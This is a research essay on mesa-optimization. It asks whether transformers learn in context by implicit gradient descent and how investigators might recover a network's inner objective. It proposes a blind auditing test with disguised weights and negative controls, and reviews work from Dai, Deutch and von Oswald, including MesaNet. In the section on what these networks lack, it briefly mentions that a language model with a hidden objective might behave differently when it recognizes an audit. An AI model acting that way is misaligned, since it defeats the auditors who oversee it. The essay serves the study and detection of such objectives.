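The networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained on sequences are only an apparent exception. On long regression prompts, the useless pairs they also fit pull the least-squares estimate towards half the correct matrix $W^*$. Halving the matrix lowers the training loss, because the networks were trained to predict every token, including the inputs. A predictor that applies $cW^*$ at every position has an average squared error per dimension of $(1-c)^2$ on the labels and $1+c^2$ on the next inputs. The total is smallest at $c = \tfrac12$, where it is 1.5, compared with 2 for the correct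 matrix. The mismatch is between the training loss and what the researchers wanted on the new prompts, which Hubinger and colleagues call an outer alignment problem.

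## How well can these networks test methods that recover objectives?

A one-layer regression transformer takes one gradient step on squared error, and anyone can check this against its weights. An experimenter could therefore give the network to an investigator who doesn't know the answer and see whether their method finds it. The difficulty depends on what the investigator knows beforehand:

- In a choice test, the investigator has a list of objectives or algorithms and picks the one that best matches the network.
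- In a fitting test, the investigator knows the family, such as ridge regression, and estimates its unknown numbers, such as the penalty.
- In a blind test, the investigator can inspect and run the network, but nobody tells them which objectives to consider or whether there is one at all.

Nearly all the published evidence on regression transformers comes from choice tests, which pick the best match from a list of candidate algorithms even when the right one isn't on the list. A chapter of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes linear regression as useful because the natural algorithms for solving it are known, and then examines which of them a trained transformer emulates. Akyürek and colleagues compared transformers with a list of textbook predictors. Von Oswald and colleagues started with gradient descent and added GD++ when deeper networks stopped matching it.

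Akyürek and colleagues came closest to testing whether an objective can be recovered by fitting in their noise experiments, where they looked for the ridge penalty that best matched the network. The constants in GD++ are weaker evidence about fitting, because von Oswald and colleagues tuned them to solve regression problems rather than estimating them from the network's predictions.

An investigator can also get a perfect fit with the wrong family. In the earlier two-pair example, one gradient step and ridge regression give the same coefficients, so an investigator who assumed ridge regression would report a penalty of 1 and find no error. They could discover the mistake only by testing a context in which the two methods differ.

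### Attempts in neighbouring fields

Researchers have reverse-engineered other trained optimizers with fewer assumptions. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to adjust the parameters of other problems, including random linear regressions and a small image classifier. At each step, the network received the gradient for a parameter and returned a change to that parameter.

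Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted the change in the parameters against the gradient. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line, momentum shifts the line up or down, and clipping flattens its ends. They also looked for internal states at which the network would stay if the gradient were zero, and approximated the network's behaviour near those states with a linear system. The eigenvalues of that system gave the timescales of the momentum, and in some networks the main eigenvalue exactly matched the best hand-tuned momentum value. They also found learning-rate schedules and new ways of adapting the learning rate.

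This method recovers an update rule but cannot recover an objective, because the objective is outside the network. The network's only input was the gradient, so it could be applied to any function whose gradient someone supplied. A regression transformer has the gradient formula built into its weights, so a method has to separate the loss from the rule that reduces it.

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they try to work out how a brain learns. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) reports classifiers that recognize an artificial network's learning rule from summary statistics of its weights or activations during training. The classifiers also worked on architectures absent from their training data. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) compares observed changes in neural activity with those that supervised learning and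 reinforcement learning would produce. Both methods choose among candidate learning rules. In the first, the researchers varied the loss function so that the classifiers would not depend on it.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a blind method, which extracts readable code from a trained network without a human-written program to compare it with. The method tests whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and it uses symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, on the parts that do arithmetic. The attention step still chooses between only two listed patterns. The method also needs a specially designed transformer, in which each module reads a few separate numbers and training gradually makes every choice all-or-nothing. Its output is an algorithm, and someone would still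 have to work out what the algorithm optimizes, if anything.

A brief literature search found no published blind test of objective recovery on regression transformers, though a longer search might find one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed a closely related gap, the need for more rigorous and generic methods of telling mesa-optimization apart from other forms of in-context learning.

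### What each tool can recover, and how it can mislead

Comparing predictions is the simplest tool and can rule out many candidates, but only in contexts where the candidates disagree. Some of the Markov-chain networks that Gibson and colleagues trained on many chains resembled both a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one, because both predictors gave every symbol nearly the same probability.

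Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence. In the run that Hagiwara analysed in detail, the network's average squared distance from the least-squares prediction was 0.000058, compared with 0.000061 for four gradient steps at the best learning rate tried. Hagiwara suggests that a two-layer network may be too shallow to perform enough gradient steps, but that argument is based on the architecture, not the error figures.

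Implied coefficients contain more information than a single prediction because they describe the network's response to every query in a context. However, if the network's predictions are not linear in the query, the estimated coefficients depend on which queries the investigator uses. For example, if a network returned the cube of a one-dimensional query, the best-fitting slope would be 3 for standard normal queries and 0.6 for queries spread evenly between −1 and 1. Even exact coefficients show only the result of the network's computation, and many losses can lead to the same result.

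#### Weights and formulas

Inspecting the weights gives the strongest evidence when the network is a single linear layer, where two matrix products determine the whole computation. Deeper networks are harder to inspect, and networks with the same architecture and training recipe may compute their answers differently. If a trained network used Hagiwara's closed-form construction, the divisor in its layer normalization should closely follow the variance of the context inputs from prompt to prompt. The correlation between their reciprocals was above 0.9 in only two of ten training runs, including the one Hagiwara later analysed. Another run had a correlation of 0.35 but was still accurate, with an error of 0.000095. Anyone building a test set would therefore have to verify each network separately.

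A short formula can describe a network correctly without revealing its objective. Von Oswald and colleagues extracted 16 numbers per head from a six-layer network and reproduced its loss with them, but still found the result hard to interpret as an optimizer.

A formula can also fit a network's output without describing how the network computes it. Hagiwara fitted the output with ten hand-picked terms, three of which make up the least-squares prediction. The fit explained more than 99.99% of the variance, with coefficients close to 1 or −1 on those three terms and close to zero on the rest. Any network that closely matched the least-squares prediction would give this result, however it computed its output. Hagiwara learned more by fitting separate parts of the output, which showed that one token supplied the slope and the others helped to correct the constant.

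#### Probes and interventions

Probes can find quantities that the network never uses. After one layer of the two-pair example, the context labels are the remaining errors, 1 and −0.5. A flexible probe with access to both could learn to output the sum of their squares, 1.25, and an investigator might conclude that the network represents squared error. But another probe could learn to output the sum of their absolute values, 1.5, just as well, and the layer computes neither sum.

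Interventions can show what the network uses. Gibson and colleagues removed connections by replacing the vector each one carried with its average over many prompts. This method misses a connection that the network needs if the connection carries the same vector in every prompt, because replacing that vector with its average changes nothing. A second pathway can also hide the effect of removing a connection.

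An intervention could in principle recover the shape of the loss. Between two layers, an experimenter could vary the label entry of one context pair and record how much the next layer's update to the query changes. If that layer takes a gradient step on a loss that depends only on the size and sign of each error, these changes trace the slope of the loss. The slope is a straight line for squared error and jumps between two constant values for absolute error. Integrating the slope would give the loss, apart from its scale and a constant.

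This would be close to a blind method, but its results would depend on its assumptions. A linear response to the label doesn't show that the objective measures error, because a gradient step on correlation also responds linearly. A linear attention layer can't produce a sudden jump, so the experiment would be more informative on networks with softmax or feed-forward layers.

### A proposed test

The protocol below is a proposal. It combines checks that researchers have mostly used separately.

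The organizers would start with networks whose weights they had verified, such as single linear-attention layers and the looped networks that match GD++. Because participants might recognize the published matrices, they would mix the entries of every token with a random invertible matrix and change the weights to compensate. The network would make the same predictions, but no single entry of a token would hold the label.

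They could add networks whose loss is part of the design. Von Oswald and colleagues built a "mesa-layer", which replaces the attention sum with the prediction of

$$\hat\Phi = \arg\min_{\Phi}\ \frac12\sum_i \|v_i - \Phi k_i\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2 ,$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the layer's keys and values. Training still determines what goes into the keys and values and how strong the penalty is. The organizers would have to check the penalty, because a very strong one turns the layer into ordinary linear attention, apart from scale. In the two-pair example, a penalty of $1/\lambda = 100$ gives the coefficients $(2,-1)/101$, and suitably scaled linear attention gives $(2,-1)/100$. A participant could hardly tell them apart.

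#### Contexts that separate the candidates

The next step is to choose contexts in which different procedures give different answers. One example is a context of three pairs that all have the input 1, with labels 1, 2 and 9. The table gives each procedure's prediction for a query of 1, and its prediction after each of three separate changes. The ridge penalty is 1, and the gradient step starts from zero with a learning rate of 0.5 on the average loss. Softmax smoothing averages the labels, weighted by how well each input matches the query.

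| Procedure | Original | Query changed to 2 | Label 9 changed to 21 | All inputs and query doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Least absolute error | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ridge regression | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3.7 |
| One gradient step | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Softmax smoothing | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

In the original context, the gradient step looks like least absolute error, and smoothing looks like least squares. Changing the query distinguishes smoothing from least squares, but not the gradient step from least absolute error. Changing one label distinguishes the second pair. Participants could use contexts like these to form a hypothesis, and the organizers would keep others back for scoring.

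#### Scoring

Participants would submit a loss, a starting point and an update rule. The organizers would use all three to predict the network's outputs in new contexts, including relabelled and rescaled ones. The loss alone isn't enough, because someone who knew only that the network reduces squared error might predict 4 in the last column of the table, while a network that takes one fixed step would output 8. If the network has several layers, the organizers could also change a label entry partway through and score how well the submission predicts the network's response.

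Resemblance to the squared-error formula would be a poor measure of success, because a different loss with a different preconditioner may describe the same updates. If two such descriptions predict equally well in every context and under every intervention, the test gives no reason to prefer one.

The organizers would need to lock each submission in full before revealing the new contexts. Otherwise a participant could choose a new preconditioner for each context and make almost any loss fit. They should also compare each submission with a generic model trained to imitate the network's outputs. A recovered objective is useful only if it predicts better than the imitating model on some inputs, most plausibly those far from that model's training data.

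#### Negative controls

Some networks in the test should have no context loss of the expected kind, so that a method can fail by finding one everywhere.

- *Fixed coefficients.* In a network like the control that Akyürek and colleagues trained, changing the context labels should have little effect on the predictions. A method that still reports squared error has produced a false positive.
- *Memorized tasks.* A network that has stored the slopes 1 and 3 should predict with a slope close to 3 when the context has a slope of 5. Least squares would use 5. The context loss can only help the network choose between the stored slopes.
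- *Kernel smoothing.* A softmax smoother can never predict a value above the largest label or below the smallest.

The smoothing control needs a careful answer key. For any one query, a weighted average of the labels is the number $c$ that minimizes $\sum_i a_i(y_i-c)^2$, where $a_i$ are the weights, so a participant who reported squared error would be partly right. But the weights change with the query, so no single coefficient vector applies to the whole context. The organizers should ask participants to explain this distinction, not just name a loss.

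### Why new training data don't plant a new loss

If every network in the test reduced squared error, participants would soon guess the answer, so the organizers would want networks with other inner losses. Changing the training data seems an easy way to get them, since statistics textbooks pair absolute error with Laplace noise, and the lasso with coefficients drawn from a Laplace distribution.

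These pairings hold for the most probable coefficients, but a network trained on squared error approaches the posterior mean. The two are the same in the normal case described earlier but usually differ with a Laplace prior. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) notes that the most probable coefficients are the lasso solution, which can contain exact zeros, while samples from the full posterior are not sparse. *Privacy-Accuracy Trade-offs in High-Dimensional LASSO under Perturbation Mechanisms* (2026) obtains the lasso by sharpening the posterior until all its probability is at the peak, which squared-error training does not do.

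The lasso estimate and the posterior mean can differ greatly when the context is short. Suppose the context is the single pair $(1,1)$, the noise is normal with variance 1, and the coefficient has the prior density $\frac12 e^{-|w|}$. The matching lasso minimizes $\frac12(1-w)^2+|w|$ and gives exactly 0, while the posterior mean is about 0.50. The posterior mean always increases with the label, so in this one-dimensional case it minimizes squared error plus some penalty, but not the lasso's penalty.

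Laplace noise causes the same problem. For example, three inputs of 1 might have labels 0, 0 and 6, with noise of scale 1 and almost no prior information about the coefficient. Least absolute error then gives 0, least squares gives 2, and the posterior mean is about 0.66. An answer key that listed absolute error would be wrong, and a participant who correctly rejected it would lose marks. The estimates usually move closer together with much longer contexts, so the organizers might not notice their mistake.

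Changing the outer objective doesn't solve this either. Training on absolute error makes a network approach the posterior median, which in the lasso example is about 0.43, not 0, if the query label has no noise.

#### Planting the solution

A better way would be to adapt Hagiwara's experiment, which used the least-squares prediction as the training target. An experimenter could solve each context with the lasso or least absolute error, then train the network to reproduce the answer. If training succeeded, the organizers would know which solution the network computes.

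Researchers still wouldn't know how the network reaches the minimizer. Many losses have the same minimizer in each context, and the network might not follow any of them step by step. Training a network to copy a single step can also fail. Zhang and Cao trained a softmax layer to copy a plain step, and it learned a normalized one.

The mesa-layer's inner objective is known because its designers wrote the loss into the architecture. But this means training didn't produce the objective, and the reason to study these networks was to learn about objectives that training produces. Single linear layers remain the best test cases because training produced their computation and researchers can check it in the weights.

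### What these networks lack

A method could pass every test on regression transformers and still fail on the systems that worry safety researchers. Regression transformers take no actions and their predictions don't affect the next input, so an investigator never has to work out what effect on its surroundings the network is optimizing for. The investigator can also choose any context and query, whereas someone watching an agent may see only the situations the agent has steered itself into.

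The networks have no long-term goals either. Their implicit weights disappear at the end of each prompt, and the next prompt starts from the same stored weights. Tests on these networks therefore can't show whether a method would recognize a goal that persists across many tasks, or one that leads a system to accept a worse result now for a better one later.

Training doesn't reward the networks for hiding their computation. In the proposed protocol, the organizers add the disguise, and it stays the same throughout the test. A language model with a hidden objective might behave differently when it recognizes an audit. Anthropic's auditing exercise is a better test in that respect, although its researchers deliberately trained the objective into the model.

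Finally, the basic networks contain only one objective. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze, by contrast, an investigator has to decide whether the agent's objective is to reach doors or red objects. In regression networks that can either memorize or generalize, two procedures compete to some extent, but both serve the same task of predicting the query. To test whether a method can detect a harmful goal alongside a harmless one, researchers would need networks that contain both.

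## Do language models learn from their prompts in this way?

A language model that correctly completes a list of examples has used them without changing its weights, as a regression transformer does. The claim that it does so by gradient descent can mean that the prompt affects the model much as fine-tuning, or further training of its own weights, on the same examples would. It can also mean that the model fits a small inner model, like the implicit weights of a regression transformer, and predicts with that. Most of the direct tests concern the first interpretation and offer little support for it. Whether language models fit some smaller inner model is still an open question.

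### The case for a likeness

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, began with the algebra of an attention head. Let $X'$ hold the tokens of the worked examples and $X$ the tokens of the question that follows them. Without the softmax, the head's output for a query vector $q$ splits into two parts:

$$W_VX(W_KX)^\top q + W_VX'(W_KX')^\top q = \left(W_0 + \Delta W\right)q .$$

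The matrix $W_0$ is what the head would apply if the prompt contained no examples, and the examples add

$$\Delta W = \sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top .$$

A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of this form, where each term is an error signal multiplied by an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

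They compared the two on real text, using two pretrained GPT models and six classification datasets, with up to 32 examples in a prompt. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, taking one step per example, on the same examples and in the same order as in the prompt.

| Measure | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
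| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention weights within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

The high overlap in the first row is weak evidence that prompting works the way fine-tuning does, because prompting was much more accurate in these tests. On SST2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with a prompt. A method that accurate will make most of fine-tuning's few corrections, whatever its mechanism.

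Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new attention layer, which imitates momentum by adding a running average of past values to the attention output. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six prompted tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. The result is hard to interpret because the running average also gives more weight to recent tokens, which Dai and colleagues say helps language modelling anyway.

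Induction heads provide another link to language models. In their paper on sequence prediction, von Oswald and colleagues cite evidence from Olsson and colleagues (2022) that language models get better at in-context learning at about the time in training when induction heads appear. The first layer of an induction head binds tokens together, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest that this may be one part of a larger circuit for mesa-optimization.

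Von Oswald and colleagues' small networks also show an early rise in error on regression prompts, which matches a known oddity of language models called early ascent. These parallels are suggestive, but token binding is just as useful to a circuit that copies as to one that fits a regression. The researchers themselves note that their sequences lack the deep hierarchical structure of language.

### An identity that holds for any loss

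The algebra of Dai and colleagues proves less than it seems to. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, review the exact version of the identity. If gradient descent trains a linear layer on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the layer's output for a new input $q$ is

$$W_Tq = W_0q + \sum_{t=1}^T v_t\,(x_t^\top q),$$

where $v_t$ is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, times the learning rate. This holds for every differentiable loss, so the form of the sum carries no information about which loss produced it.

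The identity also works in reverse. Choose any keys $k_i$ and any values $v_i$, even random ones. The sum $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$ is then a gradient step, with learning rate 1, on the familiar correlation loss

$$-\sum_i v_i^\top Wk_i .$$

Every linear attention layer therefore performs gradient descent in this sense, including an untrained layer whose output is useless. In the one-layer regression network, researchers could check that the values contained the labels and that the step reduced squared error. A language model's values are its token representations multiplied by $W_V$, and the identity is no evidence that they measure an error.

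Dai and colleagues also list four properties that prompting and fine-tuning share: both perform gradient descent, use the same examples, take them in the same order and act through attention keys and values. The first restates the identity, and the other three result from the restrictions they placed on fine-tuning, so only the numerical comparisons could have come out differently.

#### Rewriting a whole block

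An exact rewriting is possible even with softmax attention. Suppose the attention layer passes a vector $a$ to a feed-forward weight matrix $W$ when the question stands alone, and passes $a+\delta$ when examples come first. Provided that $a$ isn't zero,

$$W(a+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}\right)a .$$

The examples thus have the same effect as a change to the weights. With $W=I$, $a=(1,0)$ and $\delta=(0,2)$, the updated matrix has rows $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$ and maps $a$ to $(1,2)$, as required. Dherin and colleagues (2025) derive an identity of this kind in *Learning without training*, and also write the successive changes as gradient steps on a loss that differs from token to token.

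The rewriting is correct, but it would also be correct if the examples were random words. The updated matrix also depends on $a$, so the "fine-tuned" weights differ for each question, whereas real fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all questions. Any change $U$ to a matrix $W$ is a gradient step on the loss $-\operatorname{tr}(U^\top W)$, which nobody can write down until they know $U$. An algebraic rewriting of a language model's forward pass therefore doesn't give researchers a loss they could state beforehand, as they could with squared error.

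### What the similarity scores measured

The measured similarities are low, and some have causes unrelated to learning. Dai and colleagues scaled each attention output to length 1 before comparing how the outputs changed. Deutch, Magar and colleagues showed in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) that this scaling can make unrelated changes look similar.

Let $z$ be the output without examples. Suppose prompting adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds another, $r'$. Both are $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$ and perpendicular to it and to each other, as long random vectors nearly are. The new outputs are then twice as long as $z$, and after scaling the two changes are

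$$\frac{r-z}{2\|z\|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{r'-z}{2\|z\|}.$$

Their cosine similarity is ¼, higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the scaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The comparison of attention weights had a similar fault. It compared the weights after prompting with the weights after fine-tuning. Both start from the same weights, so the score is high even if prompting and fine-tuning change them in unrelated ways. Comparing only the changes reduced the average score from 0.435 to 0.267.

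Deutch and colleagues then ran the same tests on a network with random weights. Such a network can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows must come from the architecture or the measurement. On five of the datasets, the changes in attention output had an average similarity of about 0.09 in both the trained and the untrained network. For changes in attention weights, the average was about 0.22 in the trained network and 0.15 in the untrained one, and the trained network scored higher on three of the five datasets. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones. The first measure supports this conclusion, but the second is consistent with a small effect of training.

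#### Information from later layers

The structure of a transformer also gives reason to doubt that a prompt imitates fine-tuning. In backpropagation, a layer's gradient depends on all the layers after it, but during a forward pass a layer receives information only from the layers before it, so it can't compute that gradient.

Deutch and colleagues tried a form of fine-tuning without this problem. They converted each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token and used that prediction's loss to update only that layer. The average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention output, and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. The improvement suggests that the flow of information matters, although Deutch and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could have irrelevant causes. Even the higher similarity for attention output, 0.167, corresponds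 to an angle of about 80° between the two changes, and 90° would mean no similarity.

These results are evidence against the idea that a prompt fine-tunes the model itself, but not against an inner learner of the kind found in regression transformers. That learner's gradient is taken with respect to a small set of implicit weights rather than the network's own parameters, and each layer can compute it from the outputs of earlier layers.

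### Weights and example order in a pretrained model

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to inferring anything about language models from regression networks. Researchers train regression networks only on input–label pairs, from exactly the type of problem they later test, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. Some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on one task, but this doesn't imply that pretraining produces such weights, or that they would work for every task.

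Some of their evidence comes from the weights of LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In the one-layer construction, the key and query matrices are almost entirely zeros. If the construction were scaled up to LLaMa's token size, more than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices would be zero, but LLaMa's actual matrices are far less sparse.

This objection is weak because the zeros depend on the coordinates in which the construction stores inputs and labels. Mixing the entries of every token, as in the disguise proposed for blind tests, would remove nearly all the zeros without changing the predictions. Different weights can carry out the same computation, so it is also not decisive that the weights of GPT-J, another language model, kept changing during training while its in-context accuracy stayed about the same.

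Shen and colleagues' test of example order provides better evidence. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the gradients of all the examples, so it gives the same result in any order. They gave LLaMa-7B eight examples from a news-classification dataset in ten different orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. The model was sensitive to the order, so its in-context learning can't be exactly equivalent to full-batch gradient descent.

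This objection doesn't apply to the fine-tuning that Dai and colleagues used, because it takes the examples one at a time. An inner learner's predictions can also depend on the order of the examples. Suppose a network has two layers of the gradient construction, and each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, as in a language model. The two context inputs and the query are all 1, and the step size on the summed loss is ½. The network predicts 1 if the labels are 2 and then 0, but 1.5 if they are 0 and then 2. With unrestricted attention, it would predict 1 for both orders. Order sensitivity therefore rules out exact full-batch gradient descent but not every gradient-based procedure.

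Shen and colleagues also compared prompting a model to fine-tuning all or selected parts of it, and found that the two changed its output probabilities differently. This is further evidence against a general equivalence, though a language model could still be fitting some inner model that the researchers didn't test. They regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis. The models in all these experiments were much smaller than the leading models of 2026, which could behave differently.

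### Recognizing a task and learning one

In a prompt like the earlier translation example, the model may only need to recognize the task. Suppose another prompt pairs Japan with the yen and Mexico with the peso, then gives India. No learning procedure could work out the rupee from those two pairs alone. A regression prompt with enough noiseless pairs, by contrast, contains everything needed to work out the answer.

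Gradient descent could still contribute to the currency answer. If the model represented countries and currencies as vectors, it could fit a linear map from one to the other. But the vectors have thousands of dimensions, so two pairs would rule out almost no maps. Gradient descent would find the right map only if training had already arranged the vectors so that a simple map worked, and the answer would then come mostly from the stored representations.

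Language models may therefore use their prompts more like the regression networks that memorized a small set of tasks and used the context to choose among them. Dai and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Xie and colleagues (2022), who explain in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference about a concept that the examples share.

#### Copying and task vectors

An induction head offers a simpler explanation for some prompts. Because it only copies, it can't produce "rupee" unless the word is in the prompt. But it could classify a new sentence by finding the most similar examples in the prompt and copying their labels. Such lookup is inefficient in high dimensions, but von Oswald and colleagues note that a network can reduce the problem by first learning a suitable representation of the data. Pretraining gives a language model ample opportunity to learn one.

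Another possibility is that the model compresses the examples into a task vector, an internal vector that represents the task. A clear example is the vector that identified the training chain in Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain networks. A network can identify a known chain from a shorter sequence than it needs to estimate the chain's probabilities afresh, but only if it stored the chain during training. This would suit a language model, which has stored a great deal and often receives only a few examples.

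Hendel, Geva and Globerson reported similar vectors in pretrained language models in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). When they took a vector from a prompt with examples and inserted it into the model as it processed a question without examples, the model performed the task shown in the examples.

Finding a task vector doesn't rule out an inner learning procedure. A regression transformer's implicit weights are also in its activations and summarize the context, so an experimenter might be able to transplant them in the same way. To distinguish learning a task from recognizing one, researchers need tasks that the model can't have stored.

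#### Regression problems as text

Regression with freshly drawn coefficients is hard to solve by recall and easy to write out as text. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu and colleagues (2024) gave language models numerical examples in a prompt and found that some, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, could rival standard methods such as random forests. So those models can apparently do more with a prompt than recognize a familiar task.

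However, to identify the method that language models use, researchers would have to repeat the comparisons made on small networks, with short contexts and noisy labels. Even if the predictions matched least squares, the result would apply only to numerical prompts and would not explain the currency example.

### Layers built to minimize a regression loss

Designers can build an inner objective into a model instead of looking for one in an existing language model. Von Oswald and colleagues did this with the mesa-layer, partly to test their theory. If ordinary transformers use many layers to approximate least squares, a layer that computes it directly should do better. On the synthetic sequences, a network with one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer predicted better than transformers with seven layers.

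The original layer was hard to use at scale, because it had to process the tokens of a training sequence one after another. In a network with about 400 million parameters, it was roughly ten times slower than the later version. It also couldn't be combined with learned forgetting, and its perplexity was about 23% worse. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.)

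The 2025 MesaNet paper solves both problems. In each head of its new layer, von Oswald and colleagues use a matrix $\Phi$ that maps keys to values. At token $t$, the head looks for the $\Phi$ that minimizes

$$\frac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t} c_{tt'}\,\|v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\|^2 + \frac12\operatorname{tr}\left(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top\right).$$

The weights $c_{tt'}$ come from learned gates that decide how strongly to store each pair and how quickly to forget it. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ sets a ridge penalty. The head's output for a query vector $q_t$ is then

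$$G_t(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t,$$

where the head updates two matrices at every token:

$$G_t = \gamma_tG_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top,\qquad H_t=\gamma_tH_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tk_t^\top .$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the storing gate and $\gamma_t$ the forgetting gate, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a one-dimensional head with $\Lambda=1$ receives the key 1 twice, first with value 0 and then with value 4. If it stores both pairs fully and forgets nothing, $G=4$ and $H=2$, so $\Phi=4/3$. If it forgets half of the first pair, $H$ falls to 1.5 and $\Phi$ rises to 1.6, closer to the more recent value, 4.

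#### Cost and performance

The head solves the equation $(H_t+\Lambda)x=q_t$ without calculating the inverse matrix. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves an estimate of $x$ step by step, and then multiplies the result by $G_t$. With zero steps, the estimate is $q_t$ and the layer is ordinary gated linear attention. The number of operations grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

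Von Oswald and colleagues trained with 30 steps. At test time they let each head stop once its error was small enough, which reduced the average number of steps to about 9 with no loss of accuracy. The extra matrix takes less than 1% of the model's total memory.

The experiments used models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens of text. The baselines included a transformer with softmax attention and several recurrent networks, which store the context in a memory of fixed size. MesaNet's average perplexity over six text collections was 13.79, slightly better than the 13.87 of Gated DeltaNet, the best recurrent baseline. The transformer's was about equal to MesaNet's. The next table gives the billion-parameter models' scores on three groups of tasks, where higher is better.

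| Task | MesaNet | Best rival recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs a long context | 45.0 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Recalling information from the context | 41.8 | 40.5 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 10.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

MesaNet predicted better than the transformer early in a text and worse later. The large gap in recall is plausibly due to the limited capacity of MesaNet's linear map. With keys of 128 numbers, as in these models, a linear map can fit arbitrary values exactly for at most 128 independent keys, while the context contained up to 2,048 tokens. Softmax attention keeps every token and can look up any of them.

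The mesa-layer's success on the synthetic sequences supported the theory that transformers approximate least squares. The language results give the theory only limited support. They show that least squares is a useful component for a language model, but the recall scores suggest that ordinary transformers also do something a least-squares memory of this size cannot.

Related layers use different inner losses or reduce them in different ways. DeltaNet uses the delta rule, while Titans takes gradient steps on small batches of pairs and adds momentum. Atlas resembles the mesa-layer but fits only a sliding window of recent tokens, and its inner model can be nonlinear.

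### How much of MesaNet's objective is known?

MesaNet operates at the scale of a small language model, and its layer is known to minimize a stated objective. An experimenter can read the keys, values and gates from the activations and calculate every head's loss on any text. Nobody can do this for an inner objective in a standard language model.

But the formula doesn't specify what the heads fit. In a regression transformer, the experimenter chooses the numbers used as inputs and labels. In MesaNet, learned matrices produce the keys and values, and in every layer after the first, those matrices act on the results of earlier layers. One head might learn to associate a name with the word that follows it, and another might relate two features that have no simple description, but both would minimize the same formula. Von Oswald and colleagues make a related distinction when they connect their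 work to mesa-optimization. They say that the designers supply the optimizer, but the objectives are found through training on text.

The learned objectives also vary within one network. In most layers, the equations of one or two heads become harder to solve as the text gets longer, while those of the other heads stay easy. How easy an equation is to solve hints at how the head uses its memory, but doesn't show what the stored pairs mean.

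A head's loss also doesn't show how the network uses the head's output. After the head fits its values, another learned matrix transforms the output, which is then added to the token's representation. If that matrix multiplies the output by $-1$, the head still minimizes its loss perfectly but pushes the representation away from the values it fitted. Later layers can also ignore the output or use it to select between two unrelated continuations. A researcher would still have to interpret a whole MesaNet's representations to learn what it is trying to predict or bring about, as with any other language model.
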